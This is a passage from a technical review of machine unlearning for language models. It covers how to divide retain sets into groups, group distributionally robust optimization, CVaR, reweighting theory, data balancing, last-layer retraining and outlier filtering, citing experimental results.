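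The warning about single examples applies to retain sets too, even with excess loss. Subtracting the original model's loss removes part of the problem, because a garbled sentence has a high loss under that model as well, but random variation remains. Suppose an intervention did no real damage, but the losses on single examples moved up or down randomly with a standard deviation of 0.2. The worst tenth of examples would still show a mean damage of 0.35, whereas the mean over a named group of 100 examples would have a standard error of 0.02.

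### Subjects, links and similarity

Grouping by topic or benchmark subject is the simplest option, since MMLU is already divided into 57 subjects. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning*, tested a similar grouping with invented employment contracts and contracts for sales between companies. They made three models forget one contract, then asked about two retained contracts, one of each type, that shared no parties with the forgotten one. After Llama2-7B forgot an employment contract by gradient ascent, its answers scored 0.744 on the retained employment contract and 0.950 on the sales contract. The retained contract of the same type as the forgotten one scored lower in 26 of 30 combinations of model, method and forgotten type. But each type has its own template, so the groups also differ in wording.

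Another approach chooses neighbours by the links between people or things. For each of 20 famous people, Choi and colleagues took neighbours whose Wikipedia pages linked to and from the person's page, and kept the 10 with the most page views. Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2026), in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, point out that this rule excludes neighbours linked in only one direction. The page on the historian Benedetto Varchi links to Florence, his birthplace, but the page on Florence does not link back. The retain set would therefore leave out facts about Florence, although forgetting where Varchi was born could affect them.

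Qiu, Shen and colleagues found that information with more links to other information is much harder to forget. With gradient difference on Llama2-7B, the score on a forgotten contract fell only to 0.654 when both companies had many other contracts, but to 0.283 when one of them had few. The effect on retained contracts was weaker. They scored lower in 11 of 15 comparisons when the forgotten contract was the better connected one, usually by 2 to 8 points.

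A developer can also group retained examples by their similarity to the forget set inside the model. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* attributes unintended damage to features that the model learned together in pretraining, and to closeness in meaning. Similarity of gradients has the most direct connection to damage. After one small step of gradient ascent on the forget set, the loss on a retained example $x$ changes by approximately

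$$\eta\,\bigl\langle \nabla\ell(x;\theta),\, \nabla L(\theta; D_f)\bigr\rangle,$$

so grouping by this inner product is the same as grouping by the damage expected from the first step. Dolgova and Stich's one-step test measures this damage without computing a separate gradient for each example.

The tests on Zephyr suggest grouping by context, with harmless questions that follow forbidden material in a separate group. Bushipaka and colleagues describe related experiments by Thaker and colleagues, who put a forget question and a retain question into one prompt. The unlearned models tended to either answer both or refuse both.

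### Questions of the same form

In *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, Chang and Lee (2025) compared groups of questions based on links, profession and sentence form. If the forget set includes "When was J. K. Rowling born?", a question about Emma Watson belongs to the linked group, one about Mark Twain belongs to the same-profession group, and "When was Nelson Mandela born?" belongs to the same-form group.

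To find sentences of the same form, they replaced names, dates and titles with a placeholder and counted the single-character edits needed to turn one question into another. Two questions have the same form if

$$1 - \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{length of the longer question}} \ge 0.75.$$

They kept the other two groups separate by allowing only questions that scored 0.4 or less.

They then made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget 150 questions about 10 public figures, tuning four methods to reach similar levels of forgetting. The methods were gradient ascent, NPO, training on "I don't know" answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trained the model to prefer those answers to the true ones. The table shows the percentage drop in the average of four measures of answer quality.

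| Method | Linked people | Same profession | Same form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 43% | 51% |
| NPO | 43% | 43% | 52% |
| "I don't know" training | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| DPO | 76% | 70% | 82% |

The same-form group lost the most with every method. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that unlearning suppresses the stock phrasing of answers more than the facts in them, which may explain this result.

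Two further results suggest that sentence form is less decisive. When Chang and Lee paraphrased the questions, the same-form group still lost more, by 2 to 9 percentage points, so exact wording cannot be the whole cause. Questions of the same form usually ask for the same kind of fact, such as a date of birth, and that may be what matters. Chang and Lee also write that the same-form group does worst on TOFU, but their listed scores do not support this. The group lost 6 to 13 points less than the other authors' questions with three methods, and the same amount with NPO, though each TOFU group had only 34 questions. These results justify giving sentence form its own group in a retain set, but not assuming in advance that this group will do worst.

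### Training on one kind of neighbour

Chang and Lee also trained on each kind of neighbour during unlearning to see which kinds this protected. The next table shows the percentage by which the score fell with an ordinary retain loss, averaged over the four methods.

| Tested on | No retain training | Trained on linked people | Trained on same profession | Trained on same form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
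| Linked people | 58% | 50% | 57% | 54% |
| Same profession | 57% | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| Same form | 66% | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Training on same-form questions gave a worst-group loss of 54%, compared with 61% or 62% for the other two retain sets. Same-form questions also did best when a KL penalty replaced the ordinary retain loss, with a worst-group loss of 58%, compared with 64% for the same profession and 67% for linked people. Even with the best retain set, every group had a loss of about half, so choosing the right neighbours was far from enough.

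Bushipaka and colleagues studied 20 less famous people and divided their neighbours into direct ones, such as a person's birthplace, and indirect ones, such as others in the same profession. With gradient difference, using direct neighbours alone produced strong forgetting, but utility on the test questions fell below 0.20 for 10 of the 20 people, compared with the original model's overall utility of 0.73. Indirect neighbours preserved utility better, but they also supplied more than twice as much training data (1,437 questions compared with 657, including general knowledge), so it is hard to tell whether the kind of neighbour or the amount of data made the difference.

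The recommendation to use a diverse retain set is stronger than the results support. A balanced mixture of direct and indirect neighbours did no better than either kind alone on overall forgetting or utility. With NPO and DPO, though, utility for individual people rose gradually from direct to indirect to balanced retain sets.

In their comparison of sampling methods, much of the apparent advantage of using every retain question may come from more training on the forget set. The common practice of drawing equal numbers of retain and forget questions in each pass, here 98 of the 1,801 retain questions, produced little forgetting in four passes. Going through all 1,801 worked much better, but it also repeated each forget question about 18 times per pass. DPO with equal sampling reached a forgetting score of 0.79 and a utility of 0.78 after 100 passes.

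### The support limit

Reweighting cannot protect an ability that has no examples in the retain set. The adversary multiplies each example's probability by a ratio, so

$$P(x) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q(x) = r(x)\,P(x) = 0.$$

This holds for every f-divergence ball whose divergence is finite, for CVaR and for group DRO.

In the last table, for example, same-form questions lost 61% or 62% when the retain set contained none of them, only a little less than with no retain training at all. Neighbouring facts in RWKU also fared badly when the retain set contained none.

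Some protection can still extend to material missing from the training data. In tests by Oren and colleagues, topic-based CVaR lowered perplexity by about 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. Hotel reviews resemble restaurant reviews, so giving more weight to restaurant reviews in training helped with both. A developer cannot count on this near the forget set. In Dolgova and Stich's linear analysis, unseen neighbours of the forget set lost accuracy even though the model matched retraining on every retained example.

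A training run can also use far fewer examples than the retain set contains. One version of equal sampling that Bushipaka and colleagues tested uses the same first 98 retain questions in every pass. The other 1,703 questions have no weight, so any group made up entirely of those questions has no weight either.

The remedy is to add examples of the missing ability. Chang and Lee did this for sentence form by taking masked questions from the forget set, filling in names of people outside that set, and checking that the original model could answer. A developer could build the context group by placing ordinary questions after hazardous ones and using the original model's answers to the ordinary questions as targets.

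### How finely to divide the retain set

A large group can hide damage just as the whole retain set can. If the developer in the four-group example had merged group D with group A, their combined damage would be

$$\frac{0.60(0.02) + 0.03(0.90)}{0.63} = 0.062.$$

Group C, with damage of 0.10, would then look like the worst group, so group DRO would give all its weight to C while damage to the examples in D stayed at 0.90.

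Chang and Lee found a possible case of this among questions with the same sentence form. After gradient ascent, those about people had lost 51%, while those about companies, creative works, fictional characters and products had lost 79% to 84%. A group with nine questions about people for every one about companies would show a loss of 55%. NPO and gradient ascent have identical listed scores on the four non-human categories, which suggests a copying error, but "I don't know" training also damaged these categories most.

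Very small groups have the opposite problem, because their scores are mostly noise. If the true accuracy $a$ is 80%, a group of $n = 34$ questions, the size of the TOFU groups, has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{34}} \approx 6.9 \text{ points}.$$

Noise does more harm when the objective takes the worst of many groups. Suppose the true accuracy was 80% in all 57 MMLU subjects and the developer tested 34 questions in each. The lowest score would typically be about 2.3 standard errors below 80%, or 64%, and a worst-group objective would concentrate on that subject even though it was no worse than the others. Reducing the standard error to 2 points requires 400 questions per subject, or 22,800 in all.

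A developer needs fewer questions if they ask the same ones before and after unlearning. Suppose unlearning changes 10% of all answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. With 34 questions, the standard error of this 8-point drop in accuracy is 5.8 points. With a different set of 34 questions each time, the standard error would be about 10 points.

Groups can also overlap, so a developer can use several criteria without dividing the data into tiny cells. Suppose 20,000 questions are sorted by 57 subjects, five levels of similarity to the forget set, and two kinds of context. Crossing all three criteria gives 570 groups with an average of 35 questions each. Using each criterion separately gives 64 overlapping groups, and the average subject has 351 questions. The maximum over overlapping groups is still a valid worst-case objective, but it does not directly protect the intersections.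 A developer who suspects that an intersection is at risk, such as biology questions in a hazardous context, should add it as a group and collect enough examples for it.

### Working without group labels

A developer without labels can find groups automatically, as Oren and colleagues did with topics. In unlearning, the extra computation is one round of clustering, since a pass of the original model provides the baseline for any grouping. But automatic groups depend on the features the method uses. Latent Dirichlet allocation, for example, ignores word order, so it is poorly suited to finding questions of the same form.

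Sorting examples by similarity to the forget set also needs no labels, and it targets the damage that unlearning is most likely to cause. It doesn't account for which abilities users need, so a similarity bin may mix a valuable skill with trivia. Comparing sentence forms takes little compute for small sets such as TOFU's 40 forget questions and 3,960 retain questions, which need about 158,000 comparisons. The 15,651 forget questions and 90,954 retain questions that Choi and colleagues collected would need 1.4 billion, though comparing only a few typical forms would greatly reduce this.

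CVaR over single examples needs no groups, but Oren and colleagues got a perplexity of more than 80 with it, which is a strong reason to look for even rough groups first.

Collecting the examples usually takes more work than labelling them. Choi and colleagues used GPT-4o to write question-and-answer pairs from Wikipedia, producing about 4,500 retain questions for each person to be forgotten. *CURaTE (2026)* lists retain sets of 150 to 3,800 examples for four benchmarks and argues that gathering good retain data delays each removal, which is one reason its own method uses none. Dividing 150 examples evenly among 10 groups would leave 15 in each, too few to tell which group the intervention had damaged most.

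## What group-robust training has achieved, and when averaging does as well

Most of the evidence on group DRO comes from classifiers that have learned a shortcut, a feature that usually predicts the right answer but fails for a small group. Group DRO greatly outperformed averaging in the first experiments. In later studies, simpler methods closed much of the gap, such as tuning the average objective more carefully or sampling equally from every group. In unlearning, by contrast, the model starts out with the abilities the developer wants to keep, so only some of these results should carry over.

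### The founding experiments

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three tasks. In Waterbirds, a model classifies photographed birds, pasted onto new backgrounds, as waterbirds or landbirds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, so the model can rely on the background instead of the bird. The smallest of the four groups, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 images. In CelebA, the model predicts whether a celebrity has blond hair, and blond men make up 1,387 of 162,770 images.

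In the third task, MultiNLI, the model decides whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In this dataset, a second sentence with a negation word such as "never" usually contradicts the first. The smallest group contains the 1,521 pairs, out of 206,175, in which the second sentence has a negation word but follows from the first.

The experiments fine-tuned standard pretrained networks, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. Training to convergence took 300 passes through the data for Waterbirds, 50 for CelebA and 20 for MultiNLI. Early stopping cut this to one pass for the image tasks and three for MultiNLI. The table gives test accuracy in percent. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group.

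| Task | Training | Worst group, averaging → group DRO | Average, averaging → group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | To convergence | 60.0 → 76.9 | 97.3 → 97.4 |
| Waterbirds | Stopped early | 6.7 → 86.0 | 93.8 → 93.2 |
| CelebA | To convergence | 41.1 → 41.1 | 94.8 → 94.7 |
| CelebA | Stopped early | 25.0 → 88.3 | 94.6 → 91.8 |
| MultiNLI | To convergence | 65.7 → 66.4 | 82.5 → 82.0 |
| MultiNLI | Stopped early | 66.0 → 77.7 | 82.8 → 81.4 |

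At convergence, every model classified at least 99% of its worst group's training examples correctly. The remaining errors were on new examples, which the training objective does not include. Group DRO gained nothing on CelebA and less than a point on MultiNLI, but 17 points on Waterbirds.

The early-stopping rows overstate the benefit of group DRO for images, because stopping early made averaging much worse. A fairer comparison uses each method's better setting. Averaging then reaches worst-group accuracies of 60.0, 41.1 and 66.0%, and group DRO reaches 86.0, 88.3 and 77.7%. These are gains of 26, 47 and 12 points, while average accuracy falls by 4.1, 3.0 and 1.4 points.

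On the image tasks, a strong penalty on large parameters had a similar effect to early stopping. On Waterbirds, the penalized model trained by averaging got only 35.7% of its worst group's training images right, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. When a model cannot fit all its training data, averaging fits the rest at the expense of the small group, which group DRO avoids. Test accuracy on the worst group was 21.3% with averaging and 84.6% with group DRO.

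Small groups still generalized less well. With the penalty, group DRO's accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 15.4 points between training and test images in the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding a term that depends on group size:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\},$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$ and $C$ is a constant that the developer tunes. At $C = 2$, the best value on Waterbirds, the term adds 0.27 to the loss of a group with 56 images and 0.03 to that of a group with 3,498. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7%.

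Group-robust training can help even when the groups are inexact, at least when one of the attributes used to define them is closely related to the real cause of the failures. In one CelebA experiment, the training groups used lipstick as a substitute for gender, along with four irrelevant attributes such as glasses, which made 64 groups in all. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% with averaging.

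### Why reweighting can stop mattering

The results at convergence have a theoretical explanation. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) consider any method that trains on a weighted loss, including methods that change the weights as they go. Group DRO is one of these, and averaging is the case with equal weights. For a linear model with squared loss, each training step is

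$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{(t)}\bigl(x_i^\top\theta_t - y_i\bigr)\,x_i,$$

where $q_i^{(t)}$ is the weight of example $i$ at step $t$. Whatever the weights are, the parameters move only along combinations of the training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$. If there are more parameters than examples and the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point within reach fits every example perfectly. Any method that brings the training loss to zero must end there. The weights affect the route and the speed, but the final model is the same.

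For example, suppose the training inputs are $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$, with correct answers 1 and 0, and all parameters start at zero. The only reachable solution is $(2/3, -1/3, 1/3)$. Its prediction for an unseen input $(0,0,1)$ is 1/3, even if training gave the second example 99% of the weight. Changing that prediction requires different training examples, a different starting point, or a model that does not fit the examples perfectly.

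Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide neural networks, where the predictions of reweighted and ordinary models become identical as the width grows. This requires a small step size and weights that settle at positive values, as Group DRO's weights did in a small experiment with a linear model. For linear classifiers with the logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but their direction approaches that of the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, which also does not depend on the reweighting.

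A weak penalty on the parameters changes little. In regression, if a wide network's training loss still falls below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from the ordinary model's by an amount of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. The penalty therefore has to be strong enough to noticeably worsen the training fit, as it did in the experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA.

The theorem applies to infinitely wide networks in the limit of endless training, whereas the ResNet-50 had finite width and was trained for 300 passes. This may be why group DRO kept an advantage on Waterbirds. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can help, but they point to broader benchmarks in which robust methods did not significantly beat averaging even then. In a later thesis, *Contextures* (2025), Zhai still concludes that reweighting samples usually does not work as expected when the data distribution changes.

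### Balancing the groups instead

Equal sampling from each group is a much simpler way to protect small groups. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared it with group DRO after trying 50 random combinations of settings for each method and task, with five runs per combination. The paper also tested subsampling, which cuts every group to the size of the smallest before training. The fourth task, CivilComments, is to identify toxic comments, with groups based on whether a comment mentions identities such as religion or gender.

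| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Equal sampling from groups | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Groups cut to equal size | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

When Sagawa and colleagues ran their own search over settings, group DRO led averaging by 28 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA. In the later comparison, averaging did far better, and these leads shrank to 2 and 7 points, so much of the original advantage on the image tasks came from poorly tuned averaging.

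On MultiNLI, group DRO's lead stayed at 10 to 11 points, and neither form of balancing came close to it. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for a mild shortcut. Only 7% of the pairs contain a negation word in the second sentence, so the model has to learn other features, and balancing leaves it fewer distinct examples to learn them from. Cutting the groups to equal size keeps only 9,126 pairs, or 4.4% of the data. But the same procedure keeps just 3.4% of CelebA, where it nearly matched group DRO, so the amount of discarded data cannot fully explain the gap.

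Group labels mattered most for choosing among trained models. Every figure in the table comes from the settings and stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, which are examples set aside for such choices. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy across the four tasks fell from 80.5 to 65.6% for group DRO and from 73.5 to 57.9% for averaging. Averaging therefore did about 8 points better than group DRO when its models were chosen by worst-group accuracy and group DRO's by average accuracy.

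Group DRO and equal sampling often reached their highest worst-group accuracy early in training and then declined. Without early stopping or strong penalties, group DRO lost 10.3 points across the four tasks and equal sampling lost 12. Subsampling lost only 1.5, because it removes examples instead of reweighting them, which leaves the model less majority data to fit. Subsampling was also about seven times faster per pass than group DRO.

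Subsampling would be harder to justify for a retain set. In the four-group example, cutting every group to the size of group D would leave 12% of the original set. Equal sampling keeps every example available but repeats those in the smallest group more often.

### Retraining the last layer

A network trained to minimise average loss may learn useful features for a small group even if it classifies that group poorly. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a model on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94% when the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer relied too heavily on the background.

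Their method discards that layer and trains a new one on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The results below are worst-group accuracies in percent.

| Task | Averaging | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

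The new layer matched group DRO on three tasks and came within 3 points of it on MultiNLI. However, it had extra data because it was trained on the validation examples, which group DRO used only for tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining the layer on held-out data worked significantly better than reusing the original training data. They also cite a follow-up by Izmailov and colleagues, in which the features learned by averaging were about as useful as those learned by group DRO.

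On medical data, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that retraining the last layer could improve worst-group performance, but the model remained susceptible to shortcuts. Why the method works is still under study. One hypothesis was that training squeezes each class's features into a tight cluster dominated by the majority group. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that this does not seem to happen within the usual training time on four benchmarks.

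### Recent comparisons

Recent results are mixed. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), worst-group accuracy on an income prediction task was 8% with averaging and 56% with group DRO. A variant that also allows for uncertainty within each group reached 61%. DRO without groups scored only 3%, so the choice of ambiguity set again mattered more than the use of a worst-case objective.

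Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested image classifiers with little data and very small minority groups. They applied group DRO to a model that had already learned a shortcut, which is closer to unlearning than training a classifier from the start is. Methods that first identify which features the classifier relies on generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining. The validation sets were as unbalanced as the training data and contained too few minority examples to choose settings reliably.

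This makes the earlier results a weaker guide to practice. The Waterbirds validation set, unlike the training set, has equal numbers of each kind of bird on land and water. Sagawa and colleagues balanced it to make comparisons more stable, and warned that tuning would be noisier with a skewed validation set.

### Evidence from language models

Worst-case training over topics or data sources helped language models in several of the experiments described earlier. In January 2026, *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* reported a gain in mathematical reasoning. On the MATH benchmark, ordinary reinforcement learning gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.9% with one attempt per problem. A version of group DRO with class-based groups reached 37.7%, and the paper's own version reached 39.6%.

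The two versions differ in how they track each group's loss. The new one keeps a moving average,

$$S_t(g) = (1-\beta)\,S_{t-1}(g) + \beta\,\bar\ell_t(g),$$

where $\bar\ell_t(g)$ is the mean loss of group $g$ in the current batch and $\beta$ controls how quickly old results fade. Using the mean stops common kinds of problem from dominating simply because they contribute more examples. The class-based version concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, while the new one kept about 24 active. This experiment was small, and the paper calls it a "toy" study.

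The main experiments trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 14,000 mathematics problems. The share of test problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts rose from 50.7 to 55.7%, from 56.3 to 63.7% and from 62.0 to 67.6%, respectively. Mean accuracy also rose on all six benchmarks at every size, so there was no sign of a trade-off with average performance. These comparisons use each run's peak checkpoint and don't include worst-group accuracy.

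It is also unclear how much of the gain came from protecting the worst group. The method grouped problems by difficulty and shifted weight towards the groups that the model could already solve fairly often. This is partly because the reinforcement learning method compares several answers to the same problem, so a problem provides almost no signal for improvement if all the answers are wrong. A second method gave some groups more attempts instead of changing their weight, and achieved similar gains of 5 to 6 points. Both methods may have worked mainly by directing computation to problems that the model could learn from.

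Mandal and Sasnauskas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, studied changes in the mix of prompts rather than named groups. They trained on one collection of human preferences and tested on two others. Robust training made reward models, which predict which answers people prefer, more accurate on average and markedly more accurate on some tasks, including reasoning. This is evidence that robust training can improve results on unfamiliar prompts, but the models were learning preferences and did not have to forget anything.

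### Which results should transfer to unlearning

Group DRO made a large gain in a short run on Waterbirds, but this may not carry over to unlearning, where runs are also usually short. The early-stopped Waterbirds model trained for one pass, or about 38 updates. After that pass, averaging classified only 7% of its worst group's training images correctly, so the group weights could respond to a large difference between groups. In unlearning, every group starts with zero excess loss relative to the original model, so the weights cannot favour a group until training has already damaged performance on it.

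A very short run may end before the group weights adapt. TOFU's smallest task allows at most 200 draws for 198 retained authors, so if each author were a group, the algorithm would sample each about once. With a weight step size of 0.1, a single draw with damage of 0.9 would raise that author's weight from 0.51% to only 0.55%. Group DRO would then be almost the same as sampling authors equally, which is the same as averaging because each author has 20 questions. Larger groups, a larger step size, or regular measurements of damage across all groups would help.

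It is less obvious whether the model fits the retain set perfectly. A language model's raw loss on ordinary text stays above zero, so the zero-loss condition in Zhai and colleagues' theorem does not hold. But excess loss can reach zero on every retained training example while performance on unseen neighbouring examples remains damaged, as in Dolgova and Stich's linear analysis.

A developer can check for this by comparing damage on the retained training examples with damage on held-out examples from the same groups. If damage is large and uneven on the training examples, group DRO could reduce it. If the damage appears only on held-out examples, reweighting the same data is unlikely to help much. Adding examples from the affected groups or strengthening regularization would be a better first step, perhaps with a size adjustment like the one used on Waterbirds.

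Group DRO has a better case in unlearning than on most of these benchmarks because the damage has a different cause. Models do badly on small groups in Waterbirds and CelebA because those groups are rare exceptions to a shortcut, and equal sampling directly corrects the imbalance. Unlearning mainly damages groups close to the forget set, whatever their size. With 57 subjects in the retain set, equal sampling gives a badly damaged subject less than 2% of the draws, the same as an unharmed one. Group DRO can shift weight to the damaged subject even if the developer doesn't know in advance which one it will be. A developer who does know could give that subject a higher fixed weight, so an experiment on group DRO should compare it with this simpler method as well as with equal sampling.

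Last-layer retraining is less likely to transfer to unlearning. It works when the model still has the useful features but its last layer combines them badly, whereas RMU disrupts activations in earlier layers. A new last layer cannot restore features that an adjacent group needs if they are gone. If they survive, retraining might also restore some forgotten knowledge that depends on them. The benchmarks don't test either possibility, since none of them requires the model to lose an ability.

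Choosing models by their worst group should transfer most readily, because it does not depend on the training method. A developer can use it to set the retention weight $\alpha$ and decide when to stop, even while training on the average objective. Candidates should first meet the same standard of forgetting, since otherwise the rule would favour a model that has barely changed. The developer also needs enough held-out examples in every group, as the difficulties reported by Delzer and Bender show. When 50 settings are compared on small groups, the best-scoring model may owe its rank to chance, so its damage should be measured again on examples that were not used to choose it.

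## Over-pessimism and other failures of worst-case objectives

Worst-case training sometimes does worse than averaging, even on the groups it is meant to protect. *Focus on the Common Good* (Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi, 2021) points to several datasets on which group DRO performs much worse than averaging. A developer can often correct failures that come from the ambiguity set or from errors in the data, but other failures come from the choice to judge a model by its worst group.

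### An adversary with too much freedom

Hu and colleagues prove that when the ambiguity set is an f-divergence ball and the adversary can reweight single examples, ranking models by their worst-case 0–1 loss gives the same order as ranking them by their ordinary error rate. The 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate.

To see why, suppose a model answers a fraction $e$ of the retain questions wrongly. All wrong answers have the same loss, so the adversary gains nothing by favouring one over another. Uneven weights would only use up more of the permitted divergence, because $\phi$ is convex. The adversary therefore multiplies the weight of every wrong answer by the same ratio $a$ and that of every right answer by the same ratio $b$:

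$$\max_{a,b \ge 0}\; e\,a \quad\text{subject to}\quad e\,a + (1-e)\,b = 1, \qquad e\,\phi(a) + (1-e)\,\phi(b) \le \rho.$$

The worst-case value in this problem depends on the model only through its error rate $e$. For a chi-squared ball of radius $\rho$, the value is $e + \sqrt{\rho\,e(1-e)}$ until it reaches 1. With $\rho = 1$, an error rate of 10% gives a value of 0.40, and 20% gives 0.60. Once the value reaches 1, it stays there for all higher error rates, so the objective can't rank those models.

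Suppose a retain set has 2,000 questions, 100 of them in an adjacent group. One model gets 5% of every group wrong, or 100 questions in total. Another gets 90 of the adjacent questions wrong and everything else right. The second model has the lower error rate, so a worst-case objective over an f-divergence ball on single questions can't rank it below the first. A developer who chooses a stopping point by the CVaR of right and wrong answers is therefore choosing by average accuracy. The same is true of counting answers that changed from right to wrong.

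The result no longer holds when the adversary must give every question in a group the same weight. Group DRO then uses the worst-group error rate, which is 5% for the first model and 90% for the second. A chi-squared ball over groups instead uses the average error rate plus a multiple of the standard deviation between the groups' error rates. With a radius of 0.5, this comes to 5% for the first model and 18% for the second.

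Training usually minimizes a smooth loss instead of the 0–1 loss, but this only partly avoids the problem. For models with a single numerical output, Hu and colleagues prove that any point where DRO training can converge is also a point where minimizing the average of a steeper loss can converge. A steeper loss gives more weight to examples the model gets badly wrong, which makes the model more sensitive to outliers without necessarily reducing its mistakes when the data change. The objection is weaker when the training loss is also the measure of success, as it can be for a language model, because lowering the worst-case loss then directly improves worst-case performance.

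Hu and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on four datasets in which they had merged the original classes into fewer, broader ones, keeping the original classes as groups. DRO over single examples did worse than averaging on all four, both on ordinary error and on error under the worst reweighting of the groups (worst-case error). DRO over groups had the lowest worst-case error on all four. Compared with averaging, it lowered the worst-case error on a dataset of letters from 52.1% to 43.0%, but nearly doubled the ordinary error, from 17.5% to 34.2%.

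### Outliers and wrong labels

Mistakes in the data often have a high loss, so worst-case objectives give them extra weight. Suppose 1% of the examples in a retain set have wrong answers, and the model has a higher loss on these examples than on any others. They have 1% of the weight in the average, 20% in CVaR over the worst 5%, and all of it in CVaR over the worst 1%.

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) tested this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. CVaR and chi-squared DRO both had lower and less stable accuracy than averaging. After the researchers removed the 1,000 of 5,049 training examples with the highest loss under averaging, both methods became stable and accurate. This is not conclusive, since some of the removed examples may have been correctly labeled but difficult. For a cleaner test, the researchers then flipped 20% of the remaining labels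 at random. Averaging got only slightly worse, while both DRO methods got much worse.

Their remedy, also called DORO, discards the fraction $\varepsilon$ of each batch with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. If $\ell_{(1)} \ge \ell_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge \ell_{(N)}$ are the sorted losses and $k = \lfloor \varepsilon N \rfloor$ is the number discarded, the CVaR version is

$$\min_b\Bigl\{\, b + \frac{1}{\kappa(N-k)}\sum_{i=k+1}^{N}\max(\ell_{(i)} - b,\,0)\Bigr\}.$$

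The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent.

| Task | Averaging | CVaR | CVaR with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

The filter helped on all three tasks, although results on CivilComments varied by several points between runs. Zhai and colleagues chose the settings using group labels on validation data, and found no satisfactory way to choose them without labels. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that the algorithm has no convergence guarantee and that its filter can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data.

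For a retain set, the more serious problem is that a small damaged group looks just like a set of outliers. In the four-group example, group D makes up 3% of the set and has damage of 0.90. Discarding the worst 3% of examples removes the whole group, so CVaR over the worst tenth falls from 0.34 on the full set to 0.10 on the remaining examples. It would be safer to inspect the most damaged examples by hand and remove only those that are wrong.

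Inspecting the retain set may also reveal hazardous passages included by mistake. The model's loss on these passages rises as it forgets the hazardous subject, and a worst-case objective then trains it to relearn the material. Subtracting the original model's loss helps with ordinary wrong answers but not with these passages, because the original model's loss on them was low. A KL penalty towards the original model's predictions avoids the problem of wrong answers, since it does not use the answers in the data.

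Group DRO averages the loss within each group, which makes it less sensitive to isolated errors, but it is still sensitive to a group with many errors. Piratla and colleagues trained a linear classifier on two groups of 450 examples and one of 100, after flipping 20% of the labels in one of the large groups. The model could not fit the wrong labels, so that group always had the highest loss and group DRO trained only on it. In another test, with groups of 499, 499 and 2 examples, group DRO gave half the weight to the group of 2.

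Their own method favours groups whose training also helps the others. If $g_i$ is the gradient of group $i$'s loss, the basic version updates that group's weight $\alpha_i$ by

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \alpha_i \exp\Bigl(\eta_\alpha\bigl\langle g_i,\, \textstyle\sum_j g_j\bigr\rangle\Bigr),$$

then rescales the weights to sum to one. On clean test data, the highest group loss was 0.25, compared with 0.35 for group DRO. But the method aims to lower the unweighted average of the group losses. An adjacent group could lose weight if training on it raised the loss on other retained groups.

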